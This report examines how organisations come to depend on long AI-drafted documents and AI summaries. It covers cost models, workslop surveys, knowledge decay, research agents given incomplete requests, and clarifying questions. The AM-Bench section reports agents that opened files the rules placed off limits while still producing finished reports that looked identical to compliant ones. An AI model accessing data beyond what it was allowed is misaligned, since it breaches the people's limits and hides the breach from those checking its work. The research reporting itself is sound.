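# Workplace reliance on AI-written documents and the loss of source detail in repeated AI summaries

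## Why organisations come to depend on long AI-written documents

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a long text from a short request and summarise long texts. Office workers use them for both. One employee types in a few notes and gets back a ten-page proposal, which a colleague then pastes into the same kind of tool to get a few points. This arrangement can take hold without anyone planning it, because each decision to use the tool makes sense to the person making it.

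### Who pays for a document

If a document takes W hours to write and each of N readers spends R hours on it, the total time is W + N × R. Suppose a report takes six hours to write and twelve colleagues spend half an hour each reading it. The total is 12 hours, split equally between writing and reading. If a model drafts the report instead and the writer spends only ten minutes on it, the reading time stays the same, so the total falls to 6 hours 10 minutes and reading makes up 97% of it.

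So far the organisation has gained, because it gets the same report in about half the total time. But a six-hour report was worth writing only if the subject justified most of a working day, while a ten-minute report can be worth writing on a much less important subject. If the writer sends two of them, the total is 12 hours 20 minutes, more than the single old report took. If the writer sends one but makes it twice as long, so that everyone needs an hour to read it, the total is 12 hours 10 minutes. In both cases the whole saving is gone, and the writer, who has spent only ten or twenty minutes, has no particular reason to notice. Gizmodo quoted researchers who described poor AI-generated work as something that "transfers the effort from creator to receiver", but in this example good work does so too.

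Readers respond by protecting their time, which was already scarce. Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues (2027) cite a 2023 Microsoft estimate that meetings, email and chat take up 57% of working hours. Suppose a reader spends three minutes on an AI summary instead of thirty on the full report. If all twelve readers do this, the total drops to 46 minutes. Nothing else in the example saves nearly as much time, so a manager who simply tells people to read the whole report is asking them to give up a lot.

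This calculation leaves out the time lost to mistakes. The twelve summaries save 5.4 hours of reading in total. If a wrong impression of the report would take 100 hours to correct, the summaries save time overall only if they raise the chance of that mistake by less than 5.4 percentage points. How much they raise it depends on what they omit and whether anyone checks them. The person who saves 27 minutes is often not the person who later loses the 100 hours.

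The two habits then reinforce each other. Writers who expect readers to use a summary have little reason to cut their drafts. Readers are left with too many long drafts to get through without summaries, so the organisation comes to depend on tools that people had previously just found convenient.

### How much time the tools save

Measured time savings are smaller than a cut from six hours to ten minutes, but large enough to explain why people keep using the tools. In an experiment that Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang published in *Science* in 2023, 453 professionals wrote press releases, short reports and similar pieces. Those with access to ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and graders scored their work about 18% higher.

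*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani, 2026) describes a preregistered field experiment on individuals and teams at Procter & Gamble. The 2025 working paper reported that people using AI saved roughly 12 to 16% of their time and submitted substantially longer solutions. This matches the cost model's prediction that writers spend less time while the next person has more pages to read.

In a British government trial, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software, for the last three months of 2024. The Government Digital Service reported in 2025 that participants estimated they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade, which evaluated 1,000 licences over the same months, also watched people do set tasks. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without it. They saved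 almost no time on emails, and they produced slides faster but to a lower standard. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity.

These savings go to the person with the licence. In the model's terms, they cover W, plus R for whatever that person summarises, but not the extra reading that the person's drafts create for others. Weaker evidence includes a survey by the training company Blanchard, in which nearly half of AI users said they save 26% or more of their time on the tasks where they use it. Such figures are reliable only if people are candid about using AI at work, and there are reasons to doubt that they are.

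### Pressure to use AI

Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reported that workers feel pressure to use AI even when it slows them down, and that employees are lying about how much it has helped them. A month later Cawley (2026), in *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day*, reported that bosses said AI had shortened their day, while most ordinary workers disagreed. Bosses also described AI use as an appraisal issue. The disagreement could arise because managers mostly receive documents and so gain most from summaries, or equally because managers are freer to stop work early.

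The polling company Gallup found that, as of August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI daily and 32% used it at least a few times a week. Employees whose managers actively supported AI use were nearly twice as likely to be frequent users. This is a correlation, and managers may well be more supportive in jobs where the tools work. Li, He and Sun (2026), as summarised by Innovative Human Capital, examined pressure more directly. They found that monitoring of AI use and social pressure from peers both increased use of the tools among about 140 manufacturing employees. The sample is small, and results from a factory are weak evidence about offices where people write reports.

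BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports a 2025 survey of US desk workers in which 41% said that leaders had encouraged AI use without explaining how or why. These employees can comply most visibly by producing more text. Other workers resist. *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* (The Next Web, 2026) cites a survey of 2,400 workers in which 29% admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI strategy, for instance by ignoring guidelines or skewing performance data. Self-reported savings could therefore be too high or too low, though overstatement seems more likely with appraisals at stake.

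### Length no longer shows effort

A long report used to be evidence, even before anyone read it, that its writer had looked into the subject and thought it mattered, because people rarely spend days on a report otherwise. Economists call this a costly signal, meaning one that is informative because faking it would take a careless sender too much effort. Once careless and careful senders can both produce ten pages in ten minutes, readers can no longer tell them apart by length. They have to judge the content itself, which is slow, or rely on what they know about the sender.

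People judge a sender less favourably when they know the sender used AI. Reif (2024) explains this as "attributional ambiguity", meaning that AI reduces the effort and ability a result requires, so observers infer that its users have low competence and motivation. Researchers at the University of Arizona found a similar loss of trust among evaluators including legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. They trace it partly to a lasting expectation that writing involves human effort. Evaluators who were comfortable with technology reacted slightly less negatively, but they still lost trust.

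Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and colleagues tested the question with money at stake in six studies published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026. *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. Workers wrote a social media post promoting a university research platform, using any method they liked, then reported how many minutes it took. Detection software classified each post as the worker's own, AI-generated or plagiarised. Managers acting as supervisors saw the classification but not the post, and chose either to rely on the worker's reported time or to pay to verify it.

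The supervisor earned $1.50 for relying on an honest worker, nothing for relying on one who had exaggerated, and $1.00 for verifying. In the first study, with 392 full-time managers, the predicted probability of relying on the worker was 68% when the worker had written the post, 24% when a model had written it, and 11% when it was plagiarised.

The managers were judging a worker's claim about minutes spent, although news accounts tend to say they trusted an employee's "report" 68% or 24% of the time, which sounds like a judgment of a document. The difference matters because time spent is what AI use makes easiest to exaggerate: someone who needed two minutes can claim thirty. The payoffs also magnify small differences in belief. A supervisor who cares only about the bonus should rely on the worker when the chance of honesty, p, satisfies 1.5 × p > 1, which means above two thirds. If many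 managers start out near that threshold, a modest loss of confidence pushes a lot of them below it. The underlying gap in trust could therefore be a good deal narrower than the gap in behaviour between 68% and 24%. Still, trust also fell on ordinary survey measures, even after Meyers and colleagues accounted for how competent and professional the worker seemed.

The importance of the task and the supervisor's own use of AI did not affect the penalty, but company policy did. Avi Blizovsky (2026) reported in the Israeli science magazine *Hayadan* that the penalty remained when companies merely permitted AI, but weakened and was no longer statistically significant when they explicitly encouraged it. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, wrote that the penalty holds even at workplaces that encourage AI. The two more detailed accounts contradict that,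 although an effect that is not statistically significant may still exist. Blizovsky also describes a field study in which academic supervisors assessed real work by graduate students, so the research was not based only on online games.

An employee whose appraisal rewards AI use but whose boss distrusts it can escape the conflict by using AI without saying so. Meyers and colleagues worry about this "shadow AI". Hiding it is risky, because the Arizona researchers found that trust fell most when others later discovered the hidden use. When employees hide their AI use, readers can't tell which long documents AI wrote, so they discount either all of them or none.

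### Conclusions that travel without their evidence

Organisations were losing evidence as information moved up the hierarchy long before AI. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when someone draws an inference from evidence and passes on the inference without the evidence. The recipient can then do little to judge the inference except decide how far to trust the sender.

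Suppose a test engineer finds that three of forty seals leaked in the cold, and that the supplier changed the seal halfway through the test. The engineer's manager writes that the seals passed, with a minor issue at low temperature. The slide for the board reads "ready for production". Each step is defensible on its own. March and Simon were right not to regard this process as a malfunction. A board can't read test logs, and the arrangement works because somebody close to the evidence takes responsibility for interpreting it. That person gains influence and, in return, is available to answer questions.

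AI drafting and AI summarising add two more rounds of this, and nobody needs to look at the evidence in either one. When a model expands the engineer's notes into a report, it may add the words "minor issue" itself. If the director calls to ask what they mean, the engineer will have to explain words he or she didn't choose. A second model may then drop those words when it shortens the report for the director, who won't know to ask about them.

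The length of an AI-written document can hide how little information it contains. If a model expands five notes into eight pages, those pages contain only five notes' worth of information about the case. The rest of the text comes from the model's general knowledge or is made up. But readers learned from older reports that eight pages usually reflect a lot of work, and they may assume the same of a document in that format. An AI summary of the eight pages will at best recover the five notes, and it may include some of the padding instead. March and Simon's theory makes this a plausible account of how such documents mislead readers, but it isn't evidence of how often they do.

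### The workslop survey

The most quoted attempt to estimate the cost of the problem comes from BetterUp, a company that sells workplace coaching, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. They surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025 and published the results in *Harvard Business Review*. They use the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to advance the task. *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (Axios, 2025) reports that they gave respondents this definition without the name. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* lists "lengthy reports" and "overly tightened summaries" among its examples, so the term covers both the long documents and the summaries discussed in this report.

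Of those surveyed, 40% had received workslop in the past month. Respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received, and that each incident took 1 hour 56 minutes to deal with. From these times and from respondents' salaries, the researchers derived a cost of $186 a month for each affected employee. The figure for a firm of 10,000 follows directly:

10,000 employees × 40% = 4,000 affected employees  
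4,000 × $186 = $744,000 a month  
$744,000 × 12 = $8.93 million a year

BetterUp rounds this to $9 million. The Next Web gives the share affected as 41%, which yields $9.15 million and probably explains why some accounts give the figure as "more than $9 million". These totals are correct only if the $186 applies just to affected employees. BetterUp's campaign page applies it to employees in general, which would make the annual cost $22.3 million.

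The $186 also can't be the cost of one incident, although BetterUp comes close to describing it that way. An incident takes 1 hour 56 minutes, so the wage would have to be $96 an hour, or about $200,000 a year. At a more ordinary $40 an hour (an assumption that should be replaced with the actual average), an incident costs about $77, and $186 covers 2.4 incidents a month. If those are 15.4% of the work an affected worker receives, that worker receives about sixteen pieces of work a month, which seems low. Perhaps respondents counted only substantial pieces, or perhaps the estimates of share and time can't be combined.

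All of the inputs are recollections. Nobody timed the repairs or examined the documents to see whether AI had written them. The recipients were guessing, and BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"* reports only that 40% "believe" they have received it. That page also gives the sample as 1,004, while the others give 1,150. Axios points out that office workers produced bad memos long before 2022, and a reader who blames AI for every bad memo will inflate the count. The figures for senders also differ. Axios reports that 18% of those who use AI at work admitted sending unhelpful or low-quality AI content, while BetterUp's infographic reports that 53% of employees admitted doing so at least some of the time. Both can be true if the surveys asked different questions, but then the result depends heavily on the question.

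BetterUp also has a commercial interest in these findings. In its infographic, it blames poor guidance and depleted employees, recommends trust and a confident "pilot" mindset, and offers a platform that develops them. Stanford's involvement is some reassurance about the survey, but not about the sales pitch. BetterUp calls its $9 million estimate "a floor, not a ceiling" because it omits damaged relationships and staff turnover. But the estimate also doesn't subtract the value of the time senders saved or the cost of the bad work they would have sent anyway, so it could as easily be too high.

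Even at face value, $8.93 million a year is a modest sum when spread over all 10,000 employees, at $893 each. At $40 an hour, that is about 22 hours a year, or between five and six minutes per working day. British civil servants estimated that AI saved them 26 minutes a day. The comparison is rough, because the two figures are self-reported and come from different countries, but it doesn't support the idea that workslop wipes out the time AI saves. The survey is more useful for showing that many recipients feel burdened by somebody else's shortcut, and that about half thought less of the sender's creativity, capability or reliability as a result.

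### Knowledge decay

The survey estimates the cost of each bad document separately. Matthias Holweg of Oxford and Thomas Davenport of Babson College argued in *Harvard Business Review* in June 2026 that the damage accumulates. For example, an employee files a polished report containing an error. A colleague relies on it for a plan, someone else bases a procedure on the plan, and after some months the company's own records describe it less accurately than they used to. Holweg and Davenport call this "knowledge decay". Holweg, quoted in OODA Loop's *Your AI strategy may be training employees to stop thinking*, said the danger lies in poor output "at scale and in sequence" across a firm's processes.

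A hallucination is a statement by a model that its source does not support. It appears in a single text, where a careful reader can remove it. Knowledge decay is the decline of a company's documents as a whole when nobody removes such errors. It also includes the loss of knowledge among staff, and Tangermann mentions workers forgetting skills in *Companies That Embraced AI Are Now Rotting Away*. Staff who still know the business can rebuild a bad archive, but after years of relying on it they may not be able to tell that it is bad.

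The idea is plausible but untested. The Next Web notes that no controlled study has examined it and that the article draws on existing evidence without adding new data. Commentators mostly cite financial evidence alongside it, such as a 2025 MIT report in which 95% of organisations saw no measurable return on generative AI. But a company can fail to profit from AI for many reasons, even if its files are accurate. Any large firm could test the idea directly by sampling internal documents from successive years, checking their claims against the original records, and seeing whether the error rate rises faster in departments that use more AI. Holweg and Davenport object only to indiscriminate use, and think proprietary models trained on a company's own data can add real value.

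### How often AI summarises AI-written text

Nobody appears to have measured how often people use AI to summarise documents that AI drafted. Researchers have surveyed how many people use AI at work, timed people drafting and summarising in trials, and surveyed people who think they have received poor AI-written material, but none of these studies followed a document from an AI draft to an AI summary.

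Gallup's figures allow a crude guess at how often a document's sender and recipient are both frequent AI users. If 32% of employees use AI at least a few times a week, and use were spread at random, this would be true of about one pair in ten (0.32 × 0.32 = 0.10). The share is probably well above a tenth among people whose jobs involve exchanging reports, because AI use is concentrated in the same professions and firms. However, two frequent users may still write and read a particular report themselves.

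A proper count would need to establish that a model wrote the text, that the recipient had a model shorten it, and that the recipient then acted on the short version without opening the long one. Detection software can't reliably establish authorship, and employees are unlikely to admit using a model if they fear being trusted less for it. Companies that supply office assistants are in a better position, because when one supplier's tool both drafts a document and later summarises it, the supplier could match the two events in its own logs, at least for customers who agreed to it. No supplier seems to have published such a count.

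## What happens when a request leaves out a constraint

A document can go wrong before the model has written a word of it, because the person who asked for it left something out. An underspecified request lacks information needed to tell an acceptable answer from an unacceptable one. Often the missing piece is a constraint, a condition that any acceptable answer must meet, such as a budget cap. The model may then recommend an excluded option, meaning a proposal that a constraint known to the organisation has already ruled out. (An assistant can also lose a constraint that the user did state, but that has a different cause.)

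### How a report comes to recommend a rejected supplier

Suppose a pump manufacturer wants a new rubber seal supplier. Two years ago it stopped buying from Supplier B after an audit found that the supplier had moved production to a subcontractor without telling customers. Everyone in purchasing remembers this. A purchasing officer now asks an AI research tool to compare suppliers of cold-resistant seals on price, delivery time and certification, and to recommend one.

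The officer doesn't mention Supplier B. People leave out what they take to be common knowledge, which would be fine with a colleague from the same department. But the model has no access to the audit, so it judges suppliers by the criteria most buyers use. Supplier B is the cheapest, delivers in three weeks and holds the right certificates, so the model ranks it first and writes two pages explaining why, with a link for every figure.

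If the officer reads the draft with any care, they will catch the problem. But the officer may only skim it before passing it on, and the operations director, who joined last year, may read only an AI summary in which Supplier B is recommended on price and delivery. The director would think the choice was still open and would naturally tell purchasing to start talks. Somebody would then have to reopen a settled question and argue against a well-documented recommendation with little more than a memory of an audit.

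The price and certificates in the report are real, and the linked pages support each sentence. A checker who followed every link would find nothing wrong, because someone can only spot the mistake by comparing the report with a decision the company recorded elsewhere or never wrote down.

A model is probably also more likely to suggest an excluded option than a random draw would be. A company only rejects suppliers it has considered, and it tends to consider the prominent ones first, which are also the ones a model finds first. Suppose twenty firms make suitable seals, and the company has considered the five best known and rejected three. A random pick from all twenty would be a rejected firm 15% of the time, while a random pick from the five best known would be one 60% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the effect should hold wherever the model's first suggestion resembles the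 option the organisation would consider first.

A graphics programmer at a small company has described meeting with its artists to explain why the game engine can't do everything they want and to offer an alternative that works. Afterwards the artists send a screenshot of a solution from ChatGPT and ask why the programmer can't do that. Explaining is slow because they lack the technical background, and the programmer suspects that they mistake the refusal for incompetence. This account gives only the programmer's side and doesn't include what the artists typed. Perhaps they did mention the engine's limits and ChatGPT ignored them.

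No field study seems to have counted how often real workplace documents recommend options that had already been ruled out. Purchasing would be an easy place to start, since many departments keep dated lists of rejected suppliers to compare with the recommendations in AI-drafted reports. They would also want human-written reports for comparison, because new employees and outside consultants recommend rejected options too. For now the evidence comes from controlled tests, in which researchers take information out of a request and see what changes.

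### Research agents with incomplete questions

The purchasing officer used a deep research agent, a tool that searches in many steps, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for these agents called UNDERSPEC-DR.

One study first examined what people leave out of their queries. Three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, used an agent called DR Tulu for two weeks on questions from their own work. When an answer disappointed them, they rewrote the question and tried again. This gave 203 pairs of first and final queries, and in 176 of them the final query contained information that the first one lacked. Of those 176 first queries, 45% lacked some part of the scope, such as the period, place or population. Another gap was terminology, with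 37% lacking precise terms, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison. About a fifth lacked more than one of these.

Judging by the logs, researchers nearly always repair a failed question by adding something. The 87% figure can't be taken as the share of all requests that are underspecified, because the pairs come only from questions that failed the first time, and three people is a tiny sample. Of the three categories, scope comes closest to a past decision to drop a supplier, though it isn't quite the same.

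Wen and colleagues then had a model strip the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks, and checked the rewritten questions by hand. They ran the complete and stripped versions through three agents. Two were DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, which use fairly small models trained for this sort of work, and the third was GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded how well each answer met the needs expressed in the complete question. The table gives average scores, out of 1, for the complete questions and for versions with scope, terminology and preferences all stripped.

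| Agent | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-Bench | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 → 0.29 | 0.48 → 0.31 | 0.46 → 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.61 → 0.22 | 0.52 → 0.38 | 0.39 → 0.21 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 → 0.33 | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.43 → 0.26 |

Smaller omissions lowered scores less. When only the scope was removed, the agents averaged between 0.47 and 0.68 on the ResearchQA questions that had one. Removing only the preferences often made no statistically significant difference.

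Part of the drop in scores comes from the test's design. When a grader marks the answer to a vague question against the needs behind a precise one, some loss is guaranteed. A human expert would lose marks too, although Wen and colleagues didn't test one. An agent that stops to ask a question has no report to grade and presumably scores close to zero, so GPT-5.4 may have lost some marks for doing the sensible thing. The scores are best taken as a measure of how much of the missing information the agents couldn't guess.

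DR Tulu guessed wrong on a question about nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood to clot, for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, it wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved from 0.83 to 0.42. A surgeon would notice the mistake at once, but the answer covered a real medical use of the drug, so someone who hadn't seen the original question would have no reason to suspect that it covered the wrong one. The agent guessed well in other cases, such as a question about methotrexate for eczema, where it kept a perfect score even though the question no longer said that the eczema was moderate to severe.

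The citations did not get clearly worse. Wen and colleagues measured the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them, for two of the agents on two of the benchmarks. With everything stripped from the question, this share went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant. They conclude that underspecification doesn't lead to more hallucination. That conclusion is a little strong, because the measure ignores claims with no citation and about half of DR Tulu's cited documents failed to support its claims even when the question was complete. Still, as in the supplier example, checking citations more carefully would not have caught what went wrong in these answers.

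Even when all the constraints were removed from a request, the agents gave no sign of noticing that something was missing in 48% to 93% of runs, depending on the agent and benchmark. DR Tulu and Tongyi asked the user for clarification in at most 2% of runs, and GPT-5.4 did so in 13% to 18%. In the remaining runs, the agent stated an assumption and carried on. When only the scope was removed, the agents never asked for clarification in eight of the nine combinations of agent and benchmark, and in the ninth they asked in 1.7% of runs.

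In three of the four kinds of omission, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more marks than runs in which it noticed nothing missing. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents notice only the more serious gaps, which are harder to fill correctly whatever they do. If so, the comparison is not an argument against stating assumptions, which should help because a reader can see them and object.

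The search logs support the idea that agents fill gaps from habit. Wen and colleagues checked whether each word in an agent's search queries came from the user's question, an earlier search or a retrieved document. When the question left out information, fewer words came from the question and, in most comparisons, more came from none of these sources, which suggests that the model supplied them from its training. The agents also retrieved more new documents but did not use them more in later searches.

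### Fashionable defaults

Researchers have some idea of models' habits in business strategy. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) made seven leading models choose between two options in each of seven common dilemmas, and averaged each model's choices over 50 runs. Nearly all the models preferred a distinctive product at a premium price over competing on cost, using technology to support workers over replacing them, and long-term over short-term performance. The researchers call this preference for fashionable ideas over ones that suit the company "trendslop". The models differed much from each other only on whether to explore new markets or exploit existing ones.

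Suppose a manufacturer's board decided last year to compete on price. A manager asks for a growth strategy, forgets to mention the decision, and gets a report recommending a premium range. That advice would suit many companies, but this one has already ruled it out. Letting the model avoid the choice doesn't solve the problem. When Romasanta and colleagues let ChatGPT answer freely, it often recommended pursuing both options, which for this manufacturer would still include the excluded one.

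More background helped less than one might hope. In over 15,000 trials with ChatGPT, the researchers varied the type of organisation, from start-ups to banks and nonprofits, and how much they revealed about it. On average this shifted the share of fashionable answers by 11%, sometimes in the wrong direction. Another 15,000 or so trials varied the wording of the prompt. In five of the dilemmas, simply reversing the order of the two options cut the fashionable answer by 19%, which is hard to square with careful reasoning about the company. (In *Fortune*, Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, describes 15,000 simulations across all seven models, but the researchers report these larger experiments for ChatGPT alone.)

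These results call for caution for two reasons. First, Romasanta and colleagues treat an even split between the options as neutral, but there is no reason to think that half of all companies should compete on cost, and a consistent preference could sometimes be good advice. Second, the background they describe covered what kind of organisation ChatGPT was advising, not what that organisation had already decided. A model that barely reacts to "we are a construction company" might react strongly to "the board has rejected a premium range".

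### How often models guess what users leave out

Models follow single, plainly stated requirements very well, and they also meet many unstated ones. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) listed 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions). They wrote prompts that each stated ten of the 20 and checked the outputs of three models against the full list. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

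They were best at guessing requirements about format, such as opening with a short summary, and guessed 70.7% of them. They guessed 22.9% of conditional requirements, which apply only in certain circumstances. For example, a travel assistant should mention visas if the trip crosses a border, a rule that a prompt writer can easily overlook.

We can't infer much about Supplier B from either figure. A model can guess that readers want a summary at the top because most readers do, but even a very capable model can't know the result of a private audit unless it can look it up. Yang and colleagues tested requirements that reflect general good practice, so 41.1% is almost certainly far too high an estimate for facts known only inside one company.

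The correct guesses were also fragile. When a developer released a new version of a model, 5.9% of unstated requirements were met over 20% less often, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. A department that has been happy with the same short prompt for a year may be relying on a default that the next update removes.

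Listing every requirement in the prompt also causes problems, because models then meet a smaller share of them. The models met 98.7% of requirements when each stood alone in a prompt. With 19 requirements in one prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0%, missing about three, and the smaller Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. Some of the requirements conflicted with each other, but the models met others less often for no obvious reason. Automatically searching for the best subset of requirements to state improved Llama's results by 3.8% on average and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

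These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well handle long lists better. But even the older models' 85% is much higher than the chance of guessing a private fact. The purchasing officer would do better to mention Supplier B and leave out the instructions about headings and bullet points, which the model would probably follow anyway.

A model may also avoid a mistake without understanding the constraint. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, start by asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Researchers usually count how often models get such questions right. Li and colleagues also removed the hidden constraint and checked whether the answer changed, because a model that always picks the cautious option would otherwise look as if it understood. The usual scoring overstated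 how well all ten models they evaluated understood the constraints. The models sometimes missed a constraint and sometimes applied one that wasn't there. Similarly, a model that avoids every cheap supplier will avoid Supplier B, but also several suppliers the company would have been glad to use.

Giving the model access to the company's files would let it find the audit for itself, but wouldn't guarantee that it looks for the audit or sees why it matters. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested something similar in simulated environments, where an agent could discover unstated constraints by looking around. These constraints involved matters such as privacy, accessibility and the risk of catastrophic damage. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. The study used models available by February 2026, so the current best may do better.

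### Finished work that breaks an unstated rule

A missing constraint is harder to notice than other gaps because it doesn't stop the work. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured this with 48 practical computer tasks, including sales reports, meeting schedules and file permissions. Each task had one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They paired five models with four harnesses (the software that assembles a model's context and runs its tools) and ran each of the 20 pairings three times on every version, for a total of 20,160 runs.

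The researchers scored whether the agent did the work (completion) separately from whether it followed the rules in the complete version of the instructions (compliance). Agents with complete instructions finished 77.0% of runs and complied in 98.7%. When the constraints were ambiguous or missing, completion fell by an average of 2.1 percentage points, while compliance fell by 73.0. When the gaps were in the goal instead, completion fell by 57.2 points and compliance stayed above 90%.

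Users tend to notice an unclear goal because they get nothing usable back, but they are less likely to notice an unclear constraint because they still get a finished product. In one task, a DeepSeek model wrote twelve reports on website access logs, half with complete instructions and half with ambiguous constraints. In five of the runs, the agent opened material that the rules put off limits, but nobody could have told which five from the reports because all twelve files were byte-for-byte identical.

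The 73-point drop overstates the effect of simply forgetting a constraint. The constraints here are rules about access and permission, which differ from business decisions such as rejecting a supplier. More importantly, some of the incomplete requests push agents towards the violation. In a meeting-scheduling task, the complete version forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets. The incomplete version drops the ban and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". The descriptions of the restricted tools also change, from warning that the material is private and unnecessary to offering it neutrally. A conscientious temp given those instructions would probably open the files too. The equivalent at the pump company would be a purchasing manual that still lists Supplier B as a preferred vendor.

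This helps explain why, in all 20 pairings, no run with missing constraints both finished the task and complied. When constraints were ambiguous instead of missing, 33.7% of runs did both. But even in those runs, the tool descriptions presented restricted files as useful for the final submission, so this was closer to a test of mixed signals than of a partly stated rule.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how much clarifying questions would help. When an agent asked for information, they replaced the result of that run with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task, rather than answering the question. The estimate assumes that the user's answer would restore everything missing, and it ignores any violation the agent committed before asking.

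With missing constraints, the agents asked in 4.9% of runs. None of those runs had succeeded, and the matching runs with complete instructions succeeded 64.8% of the time. The estimated gain is therefore

4.9% × 64.8% = 3.2 percentage points

which raises the success rate from zero to 3.2%. For ambiguous constraints, where agents asked in 5.8% of runs, the gain is 3.1 points. Averaged over both versions, compliance would still be only about 30%.

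The gain is small because the agents rarely ask. If they had asked in every run and received a full answer, the same method would give a success rate of 76.5%, the rate with complete instructions. They asked much more often when the goal was missing, in 31.8% of runs, presumably because an agent can tell that it doesn't know what to produce. If only a constraint is missing, the agent has no sign that a rule was left out. The assistant usually won't ask about a missing constraint, so Huang and colleagues advise stating the permitted operations and data access first.

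### When a question is worth asking

An assistant that asked about every possible constraint would frustrate users, so it needs a way to choose which questions to ask. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the expected result of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of the best action without the answer.

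Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that the company has ruled out the leading supplier. Recommending an excluded supplier would waste ten hours of staff time. The runner-up is certainly allowed, but choosing it over an allowed leader would be worse by the equivalent of four hours. Without asking, the assistant does best to recommend the leader, with an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 hours. If it asks first, it can switch to the runner-up if the leader is excluded, which reduces the expected loss to 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 hours. Asking therefore saves an expected 1.2 hours, and the question takes perhaps a minute to answer.

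If the assistant puts the chance at 1%, the same question saves less than four minutes on average. That is still more than the minute the question takes, but a company might have ruled out dozens of other things with a similar probability, and few people would sit through all the questions. The assistant therefore has to estimate which omissions are likely and harmful. The agents in the tests above didn't ask, as one would expect if they put the chance of a hidden rule close to zero.

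Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask better questions for image generation. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid some of the details and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. A second model played a user who knew the full description but answered only what Qwen3-8B asked. Qwen3-8B earned a reward for each hidden detail that ended up in its final description. When allowed one question per hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained one 78.2%. When neither could ask questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses.

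The trained assistant also did better with people. In a preregistered study, 76 participants tried to reproduce a picture by describing it and answering the assistant's questions for as long as they liked, over 456 sessions. With the trained assistant, they answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9, finished in about 440 seconds instead of 534, and produced images closer to the target. The questions were about 21 words longer and the answers about 17 words longer, so each exchange took more effort from the user. The gains in similarity were statistically clear but small, and the study did not measure whether participants liked the results better.

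When Pranav M R and colleagues let the trained assistants choose how many questions to ask a simulated user, the assistants usually stopped too early, and the share of details they recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. In the study with people, the participants decided when to stop, so that study doesn't show whether the assistant could judge when it had asked enough.

Office documents would be a harder test, because the participants could look at the target picture throughout. A purchasing officer who joined after the audit doesn't know that the company has ruled out suppliers, and would honestly say no if asked whether it had.

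## What a single AI summary leaves out

Even if the purchasing officer had remembered to mention Supplier B and the model had written a sound report, the operations director might have read only a summary of it. An omission is a detail in the source that is missing from the summary, and a summary can have hundreds of omissions without containing a false sentence. Most are harmless, because the director wanted a summary in order to read less. The harmful ones tend to be qualifiers, which are the caveats, comparisons and hedges that show how far a claim holds.

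### Why qualifiers drop out

Suppose the report on seals contains 200 separate facts and the summary has room for ten. The obvious method is to rank the facts one at a time by importance and keep the top ten. This method keeps "Supplier C is 18% cheaper" but drops "The quote excludes tooling", because the exclusion matters only if the summary also includes the price. The director then reads a true sentence about a saving the company may never see.

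If a summary has room for ten facts, qualifying every claim may reduce its coverage from ten topics to five, because each claim and its qualification take up two places. The five qualified claims are usually more useful to someone about to choose a supplier, though someone who only wants to know what the report is about may prefer the ten topics.

### Decisions that change with the summary

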